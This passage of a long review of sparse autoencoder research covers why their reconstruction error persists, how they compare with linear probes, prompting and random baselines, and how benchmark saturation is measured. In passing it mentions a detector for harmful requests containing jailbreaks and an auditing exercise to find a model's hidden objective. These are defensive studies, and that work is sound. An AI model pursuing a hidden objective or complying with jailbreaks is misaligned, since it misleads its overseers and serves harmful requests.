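If the nonlinear error contains few features that an SAE could still learn, it should behave differently from the linear error. Engels and colleagues checked this in three ways. First, they again tried to predict squared length with a linear function of the activation. When several features at right angles are active, the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths, so a linear function can estimate it by adding a typical contribution for each active feature. Across 329 SAEs, this worked almost perfectly for the activations themselves, and notably better for the linear error than for the nonlinear error. The nonlinear error is therefore probably not a simple sum of features from the activation.

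For the second check, they chose an SAE whose error had linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. They also had a language model write an explanation of each new latent and then use it to predict where the latent would activate. These predictions were about five percentage points better for latents from the linear part.

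Both differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE still reconstructed 41% of the part that was supposed to contain little for it to learn, and its latents were only slightly harder to explain. Some of these latents may represent features that the original SAE had already learned but handled badly, which would fit the team's account.

In the third check, the team put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model together with one part of the error and measured how much the model's predictions improved. The parts behaved similarly, each restoring roughly as much performance as its size would suggest. Researchers therefore can't ignore the nonlinear error as noise.

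Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. As the example with red and green showed, an SAE can pick the wrong latents even when its dictionary is perfect. They replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for good latents for each activation, using the same dictionary and the same number of active latents. The total error fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. The encoder's poor choice of latents therefore accounts for little of the nonlinear error, at least when the dictionary is fixed.

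Their other attempt used information from earlier in the model. The activation at each layer is a running total to which the model's components add their outputs. The team tried to predict one SAE's error from the reconstructions of other SAEs, which were trained on these outputs and on the previous total. Each of these reconstructions predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but this figure is partly an artefact, because the nonlinear error is calculated from that reconstruction.

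Engels and colleagues concluded that SAEs could still be made "better, not just bigger". They proposed, for example, giving an SAE a small extra channel for dense signals. If they are right, widening SAEs has plateaued at some layers, but SAEs as a family have not yet plateaued, and a new idea for their design could restart progress.

### Flat tiles on a curved surface

Their method shows that part of the error remains as width increases, but it gives no specific reason why. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for the reason in the shape of the data. They start from the idea that activations lie on or near a surface within the space available to them rather than filling it, as cities lie on the surface of the Earth.

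The surface's intrinsic dimension and curvature both matter here. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along the surface. The surface of a sphere has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although the sphere sits in three-dimensional space. The curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat sheet that touches it at one point.

With *k* active latents, an SAE can adjust the strengths of *k* fixed directions, so the points it can reach with any one combination of latents form a flat piece with at most *k* dimensions. Each piece is something like one of the tiles covering a mirror ball, and a wider dictionary provides more tiles.

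The more a surface curves, the worse a tile of a given size fits it. On a sphere with a radius of 1, a tile that extends 0.2 from its centre misses the surface by about 0.02 at its edge. On a sphere with a radius of 10, which curves less, the same tile misses by about 0.002.

The number of extra tiles needed to cover a surface with smaller ones depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension. Halving the width of every tile takes four times as many tiles on a sphere, but about 33,000 times as many on a surface with 15 dimensions. Fifteen is near the bottom of the range that Zaher and colleagues estimated for the six Gemma layers where they could fit a floor. An SAE can reuse its latents in many combinations, so it needs fewer latents than tiles, but finer coverage should still require a larger increase in latents when the intrinsic dimension is higher.

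Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. They estimated each layer's geometry from one set of texts and measured reconstruction error on another. Most layers had SAEs of only two common widths, so they fitted a power law without a floor and compared its exponent across layers. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. Error fell more slowly with width in layers with more complex geometry.

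Geometry changes gradually from layer to layer, so it might predict the exponents only because it tracks depth. To check this, the team held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the rest, excluding the layers next to each block. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together gave an *R*² of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. The best prediction from depth alone gave −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average. Geometry therefore provides information about a layer beyond its position.

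The two geometric properties also tend to rise and fall together in real models, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. The team therefore created 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space and varied the two properties independently. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total, applying the same stopping rule at every width. The table covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions and gives each property's *R*², the share of the variation between surfaces that it accounts for.

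| | Rate of improvement with width | Error at the largest width |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both together | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, while curvature had more influence on how much error remained. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 completely flat surfaces almost perfectly, with an error below 0.002%.

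The team left out surfaces with six or fewer dimensions because 32 latents are enough to follow their bends. A surface with *d* dimensions can initially bend in up to *d*(*d* + 1)/2 further directions, for a total of 6 + 21 = 27 directions when *d* = 6 and 7 + 28 = 35 when *d* = 7. By the same count, a layer with 15 dimensions would need 135 active latents. Allowing more active latents should therefore help with curvature where extra width does not. Engels and colleagues found that allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error.

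The artificial surfaces seem to contradict the Gemma results, where curvature was the better predictor of the exponent, probably because the Gemma fits left out the floor. Omitting a floor lowers the fitted exponent, as it did in the GPT-4 example. At the three layers of the smaller Gemma model where the team could fit a floor, the exponent stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when the floor was included, but fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose when it was not. Most of curvature's apparent effect on the exponent was therefore an effect on the floor.

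In both models, the fitted floors were also higher at layers with more curvature and more dimensions. But each model had only three such layers, and both sets would fall into the expected order by chance once in 36 cases. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

In an appendix, they argue that curvature leaves an error that no number of latents can remove, as long as few of them are active. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' point that an infinitely wide SAE could hold an entry for every possible activation, which would include every point on a curved surface. In the paper's conclusion, they claim more cautiously that added width reduces the error from curvature only slowly over the range that researchers can train, and that settling the matter for real models would take SAEs of many more widths at every layer. Such a limit would be practical rather than strict,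 like the one that Gao and colleagues suspected for noise.

Undertraining may also account for some of the remainder. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs, with about a million latents, were trained on 16 billion tokens. Zaher and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 60 billion to be trained as thoroughly as the narrow ones. This problem affects the floors fitted to Gemma but not the artificial surfaces. Engels and colleagues used SAEs from the same collection, so short training may also explain some of the nonlinear error that seemed not to shrink as the SAEs got wider.

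### Faults that somebody could correct

Some of the remaining error comes from massive activations, the enormous values that a few positions in the activation take at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. They occur in many language models and give the attention mechanism a default target when no other token is relevant. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that these values cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers to lie along a single direction.

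This makes the usual reconstruction error misleading. An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly and gets credit for most of the variance. If that direction holds a share *w* of the variance, the error on everything else is approximately

error outside the direction ≈ total error / (1 − *w*)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The reported error was about 890 times too small, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the SAEs left almost nothing unexplained.

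Massive activations also waste the dictionary's capacity. An SAE can build the dominant direction from many different sets of latents whose other components cancel out, and the set differs between training runs. On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents to build this direction. In five strongly affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

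Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the finished reconstruction. In the affected models, this correction raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 33% to about 22%. In the other models it fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%, so in most models the correction removes little of the error.

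Massive activations are unlikely to explain the results of Engels and Zaher, because Delisle and Tan found only small effects in Gemma 2, and excluding the dominant direction barely changes the measured error of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Massive activations are also unlikely to cause the GPT-4 floor, because Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before training. Delisle and Tan found that this kind of rescaling nearly eliminated the distortion in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2.

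Dense latents seem to come from the model's activations rather than from another training fault. An SAE's latents should activate rarely, but dense latents activate on 10% to 50% of tokens and are hard to interpret. Some researchers had tried to suppress them with extra penalties during training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of all dense latents from the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, though it should have learned some if the training procedure produced them by itself. When the team instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. Dense latents also persisted with longer training.

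Many dense latents have recognisable functions. Some track a token's position within its sentence or paragraph, some help regulate how confident the model's prediction is, and some promote words that begin with a particular letter. A model needs information such as position at every token, so it makes sense to store it in a form that is always active. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

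This evidence only partly supports the view that better training would fix SAEs. It suggests that activations contain the kind of dense signal that Engels and colleagues proposed, and that SAEs represent it inefficiently. A latent cannot have a negative strength, so an SAE often uses two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. One of the pair may then take up one of the *k* active places on a large share of tokens. Penalising dense latents would remove useful information that a separate channel could carry more efficiently. Delisle and Tan's correction is in effect such a channel for a single direction, and its modest gains in most models suggest that a useful channel would have to carry more than one direction.

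### How much the error matters

Even a complete account of the error would not show how serious it is. The usual test is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and run the rest of the model on them. If its next-token predictions get much worse, the SAE has lost information that the model uses. But researchers can express the damage in different ways, and the results can differ widely. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute, but scored 98.2% on another measure.

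Both figures start from the same increase in the model's prediction loss. The measure behind the 98.2% compares this increase with the effect of replacing the activations with zeros:

share of loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*_SAE) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the loss of the original model, *L*_SAE the loss with the reconstructions and *L*₀ the loss with zeros. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 2.00, 2.18 and 12.00. The SAE then recovers 9.82 of a possible 10, or 98.2%. But replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much that almost anything would score well. A far weaker model with a loss of 3.00 would still score 90%.

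The 10% figure comes from comparing the damaged model with weaker models of the same kind. Suppose the SAE raises a model's loss from 2.00 to 2.18. If training a model to 2.18 takes a tenth of the compute needed to reach 2.00, using the SAE is equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute. A small increase in loss can correspond to so much compute because the last few hundredths of improvement take a lot of compute to achieve.

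Gao and colleagues consider the comparison with compute more natural, because even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score highly against a baseline of zeros. But the comparison requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model, which outside researchers seldom have. The relation between missing features and lost compute is also unknown, so the 10% figure does not mean that the SAE has captured only a tenth of what GPT-4 represents. The loss may not matter to someone looking for an unexpected concept, but anyone who wants to account for everything a model does would still have much to explain.

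Wider SAEs reduce the damage. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of active latents, the increase in loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error, so a floor in the error would probably also limit the model's performance. The relation broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training, so it may not hold for SAEs designed or trained differently.

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee also raised the concern that SAE errors might be unusually harmful for their size. He compared the reconstructions with activations shifted by the same distance in a random direction. Engels and colleagues recount that the SAE errors increased the loss more than the random shifts did, and that Gurnee called them pathological. Zaher and colleagues describe the increase as several times larger, with big differences between layers. If SAE errors have such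 a flaw, removing it might restore much of the model's performance without making the errors smaller.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel questioned this comparison in a reply the same year, as did Daniel Lee and Heimersheim in another. They replaced the random direction with the direction from one real activation to another chosen at random. With this baseline, the excess harm disappeared.

A likely reason is that real activations hardly vary along most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the model has little use for those directions. A random shift points mostly along them and does little damage. Differences between real activations point along directions that the model uses, and so do SAE errors. If this is right, SAE errors do about as much damage as one should expect for their size, which agrees with the third check by Engels and colleagues. An easy repair is also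 unlikely, because reducing the damage would require reducing the error itself.

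## Comparing the technique with simple and random alternatives

Researchers want to use SAEs to detect what a model represents, change how it behaves or discover something they did not expect. Reconstruction error is only a proxy for these goals, and it can keep falling after a technique has stopped becoming more useful.

Comparing the technique with a simple alternative, or baseline, can reveal a lack of progress that an overall score hides. Suppose a conservation group uses the bird program to find a rare owl. The program's overall score rises from 700 to 900 in five years, but the share of owls it finds stays at 80%. A volunteer finds 95% of the owls by picking out every recording with a very low note. In any one year, this comparison shows only that the program is not the best way to find owls. Over five years, it also shows that the improvements in the overall score haven't helped the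 program find more owls, and that further improvements of the same kind probably won't either.

### Detecting a known concept

The usual baseline for detecting a concept is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means the concept is probably present. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few latents.

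If a single latent stands for the concept, an SAE probe has very few weights to learn, so it should need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. But an SAE calculates its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. With plenty of good examples, there is little reason to expect an SAE probe to outperform a probe trained on the activation itself.

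Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, focused on difficult conditions. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples.

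Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats the baseline on some task by luck. To guard against this, the team imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on one set of examples, and then uses it on new ones. They did this with five ordinary methods, then again with SAE probes added. SAE probes are useful only if adding them raises the score on the new examples.

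With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding them also brought no meaningful average gain when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%.

In two other conditions, the examples available for choosing a method would have been misleading, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary probe. The SAE probe did no better when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and it often did worse on eight tasks where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

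One of these eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The team scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A single latent scored 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after the team translated them into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The SAE had learned a narrower concept than the researchers wanted.

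These results seemed to contradict a 2024 study in which Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study summarized each whole text by the highest strength each latent reached at any token. It did the same for the baseline, using the highest value of each activation dimension across tokens, which works poorly because individual dimensions have no special meaning.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 tasks. When only the SAE probes could use the whole text, the share of tasks they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, using a method better suited to them, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the SAE probes' wins had depended on a weak baseline.

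Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests, some containing jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying). They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as finding synonyms for words in a dangerous request.

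The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents fit them and did well on new requests of the familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The linear probe's score left no room for improvement, so the SAE probes could at best have tied it. But the experiment showed that the SAE loses relevant information. On familiar requests, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar requests it scored 0.048 lower.

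Smith and colleagues considered several explanations, only some of which imply a limit of the technique. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts even in a perfect dictionary, which would be a fundamental problem. The SAE might also have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. Or its latents might represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, in which case researchers could remove the misleading latents. The team suspected a combination of these explanations.

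The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting SAE latents, the team noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed such clues before training any of the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from what the SAE had revealed.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected in a public discussion that such experiments do not test what SAEs are supposed to do. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments test the separate hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

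Marks's argument explains why a good SAE might fail to beat a linear probe on unfamiliar requests, but not why a linear probe got worse when the team trained it on SAE reconstructions, since a perfect decomposition would have lost no information.

Marks thought it would be fairer to let people choose which latents a probe may use, based on what the latents mean. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the score on unfamiliar text by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than the scores had fallen when the text changed.

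### Steering a model towards a concept

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations. For example, adding the right direction might make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. SAEs seem well suited to steering because every latent has a direction.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detected the concepts. The table gives averages over the four layers.

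| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks the model in words to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on examples | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Uses the probe's weights as a direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
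| SAE, using labels | Uses the latent whose automatic label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using examples | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs were far worse at steering than prompting or LoRA, and those that relied on automatic labels were also poor at detection. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, well above those SAEs and about the same as the SAEs that used labelled examples. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but was worse than the SAEs at steering. A direction that is good for recognising a concept can therefore be bad for producing it, so performance on one task is weak evidence of performance on the other.

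The benchmark's choice of concepts makes the SAE results harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from labels a language model had written for SAE latents. Every concept therefore had its own latent, which should have favoured SAEs, but if a label was wrong, they judged the latent on a concept it had never represented. They attribute the poor results at least partly to the labels, which tend to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. Using labelled examples to choose latents solved the problem for detection but did not improve steering.

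Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from SAEs by changing how they chose and labelled the latents. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. They looked for latents that were active mainly on posts with a particular tag, dropped latents with little effect on the model's output as well as rare tags, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

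This restores support for the claim that some SAE latents control a model well. Jørgensen and Hansen tested random latents with automatic labels and got scores about as low as those in AxBench. Their selected latents scored higher even with automatic labels, so both the choice of latents and the labelling mattered. Steering nearly matched prompting on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears, so its remaining disadvantage was mostly in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model.

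AxBench measures how well a method steers towards concepts chosen in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 pairs that matched best. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no good latent for it. Their method also needs labelled examples, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't. Finally, they took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on these simpler concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too.

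SAE designers usually cannot run such tests on every version, so they often rely on interpretability scores instead. For these scores, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the scores predict steering performance. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them by interpretability and by AxBench steering score.

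The two rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30. If no SAEs tied, this would mean the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and too weak to distinguish from zero among less sparse ones.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how strongly each one changed the model's confidence about the next word. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, interpretability no longer correlated with steering scores. Interpretability is closer than reconstruction error to what people want from an SAE, but researchers could improve it for years and still make little progress on steering.

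### Trained and random dictionaries

A baseline can also be a deliberately weakened version of the technique. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a fully trained one, the score does not show that training has found anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports such a comparison and an experiment on artificial data.

In the artificial experiment, the team built activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the ideal settings of 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active ones. When every direction was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active latents differ between inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

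The team then made some directions much more common than others, as concepts in real text probably are. All four SAE designs now explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction error could not distinguish them. But TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Recovery depends heavily on the settings, so these percentages do not estimate how much SAEs recover from real models. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50. TopK also lost its advantage on real activations, where its handicapped versions came as close to the trained SAE as those of other designs did.

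For the tests on real activations, the team trained three restricted SAEs alongside each normal one. The first had all its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second had all its encoder directions fixed the same way. In the third, which they called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent, where random guessing would score 0.5. Editing is a score for changing one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing others.

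| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also nearly as interpretable as the trained SAE's, with average scores of 0.88 and 0.90. The study's conclusion that its baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The soft-frozen SAE equalled the trained one at editing, but its advantage over guessing was more than a quarter smaller at probing. The frozen-decoder SAE did better at probing but much worse at editing. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

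The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. In Gemma 2 2B's activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore move each latent a long way towards a real concept. The SAE with the frozen decoder still learns when each latent should be active, and probing uses only that information.

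The SAE with the frozen encoder is the most revealing baseline. Its latents respond to random patterns, yet one of them was enough to classify texts with 64% accuracy. Among more than 73,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance. About 30% of the latents also had interpretability scores above 0.7. Such scores mean little unless researchers also report what a random dictionary achieves. The study presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and explicitly not as a verdict on the method.

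### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues explain the negative results by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. Researchers start with a concept when they probe or steer, but in discovery they start with a question and look for the concept that answers it. That concept may be familiar, since someone might know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

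Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines. They selected the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

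An SAE can be unreliable and still be useful for suggesting hypotheses. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to look at protests. The researcher can then label the headlines directly, test the hypothesis and discard the SAE. In probing or steering, the same fault would damage the final result.

In another example, Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. They found that a latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model had finished a line ending in "grab it". The model seemed to be planning its next rhyme before it began the second line, and experiments that changed the latents supported this. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

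In an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar advice. They recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe when the target is known, and find SAEs more compelling when a reusable vocabulary of fine-grained concepts helps with discovery or with many different questions. One of the newer studies they cover found the usual pattern for known concepts. When researchers steered a model towards a chosen output language, a direction taken directly from the activations scored 84.5 and an SAE scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers.

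Discovery needs baselines too, and some apparent successes of SAEs have looked less impressive beside one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent active mainly on punctuation could distinguish AI-written from human-written texts with a score of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team found the same flaw in the dataset with an ordinary probe, which responded most to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

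The team found something similar in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent's predictions differed from many of the labels, and the predictions were often correct. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. An ordinary probe also exposed the mislabelled sentences, so the SAE was not necessary for the discovery, but on those sentences the single latent matched the majority vote considerably more often than the probe did.

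Marks also cited an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. Another participant in the discussion doubted whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other methods, especially those that work without access to a model's activations or without expensive training beforehand.

Marks also thought that the search for unknown concepts accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He was more interested in cases where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies, partly by relying on gender. They removed this dependence by switching off latents related to gender, without using labelled examples of gender. Here too, a simple baseline later did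 well, this time deleting gendered words from the text. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but that switching off latents might still help where no such shortcut exists.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore leaves out at least one important kind of task. Peng and colleagues also drew it after the results were known, so its agreement with those results is weak evidence for it. New comparisons on discovery tasks, with baselines as strong as those Kantamneni and colleagues used for probing, would test it better.

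### Whether the gap is closing

Losing to a baseline shows that current SAEs are not the best choice for a task. It suggests a ceiling only if the gap persists while SAEs improve in other ways. Smith and colleagues instead argued that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but a young technique can fail this test and still be improving quickly. The team also pointed out that a task on which SAEs fail can be used to measure their future progress.

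Kantamneni and colleagues measured that progress directly by comparing eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all with about 16,000 latents at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant and was considerably smaller than the differences between individual SAEs. Reconstruction clearly improved over the same period, from ReLU to TopK and again from TopK to BatchTopK.

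The same team found that SAE width made relatively little difference to probing, although wider SAEs reconstruct activations better. Both results resemble the owl example, where the overall score rises but the useful score hardly changes. But eight designs are too few to rule out a modest trend, and the comparison includes none from 2025 or 2026.

Smith and colleagues closed about half of the gap between SAEs and the linear probe on harmful requests by taking SAEs trained on general text and training them further on conversations. Some of the gap therefore came from a shortage of suitable data, which counts as a stall. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations worked no better, and neither did resetting some of the latents or adding the requests themselves to the training data. The team thought their measurements might have been too noisy to show smaller gains.

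Progress on steering has been clearer. Wang and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen, raised AxBench scores by choosing latents better, without changing SAE training. The earlier scores had therefore understated what existing SAEs could do, partly because nobody had a good way to search their latents.

The gap between a technique and its baseline can also widen because the baseline improves. In AxBench, prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored about 0.16 and 0.17. Larger models follow instructions better, so prompting improves whenever the models do. Researchers need to compare a technique with a fixed baseline to tell whether it is still improving, and with the best current alternative to decide whether to use it. A technique can improve steadily against the fixed baseline while falling further behind the best alternative.

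## When a benchmark stops showing progress

Comparing a technique with a baseline only works if the test can still detect an improvement. Most fields share a few tests, called benchmarks, each with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Researchers track progress by the best scores over time, but those scores can level off while systems are still improving, or keep rising after a technique has stopped improving.

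### Measuring how crowded the top is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stagnation from saturation. A benchmark has stagnated when its scores no longer separate the best systems from one another. It is saturated when those systems also score close to the maximum. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again once somebody builds a better system, but a saturated one will not.

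To measure the crowding, the team compares the first and fifth systems on a leaderboard. A gap between two scores means little if a different selection of questions could easily have reversed it. When a system answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the usual standard error of its score is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The team replaces *n* with a smaller effective size:

*n*_eff = *n*^α, with α = 0.5

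A benchmark with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The standard error of the gap between the top score *s*₁ and the fifth score *s*₅ is then

SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*_eff)

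Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range *R*, and a final step turns *R* into an index between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE,  *S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two systems tie and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. The team calls saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. The table shows three cases, each with 10,000 questions and a gap of two percentage points.

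| First and fifth score | Exponent α | SE | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 and 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 0.32 and 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 0.92 and 0.90 | 1 | 0.004 | 4.9 | almost 0 |

In the second case even the best system gets two thirds of the questions wrong, yet the index is higher than in the first, because chance affects scores more in the middle of the scale than near the top. The formula has no term for the distance to a ceiling. The team had no independent estimate of the ceiling, such as neuroscientists get by repeating a measurement, so it used the best score so far instead. The index therefore detects when the top scores are close together but not why, and it gives high values to both stagnated and saturated benchmarks.

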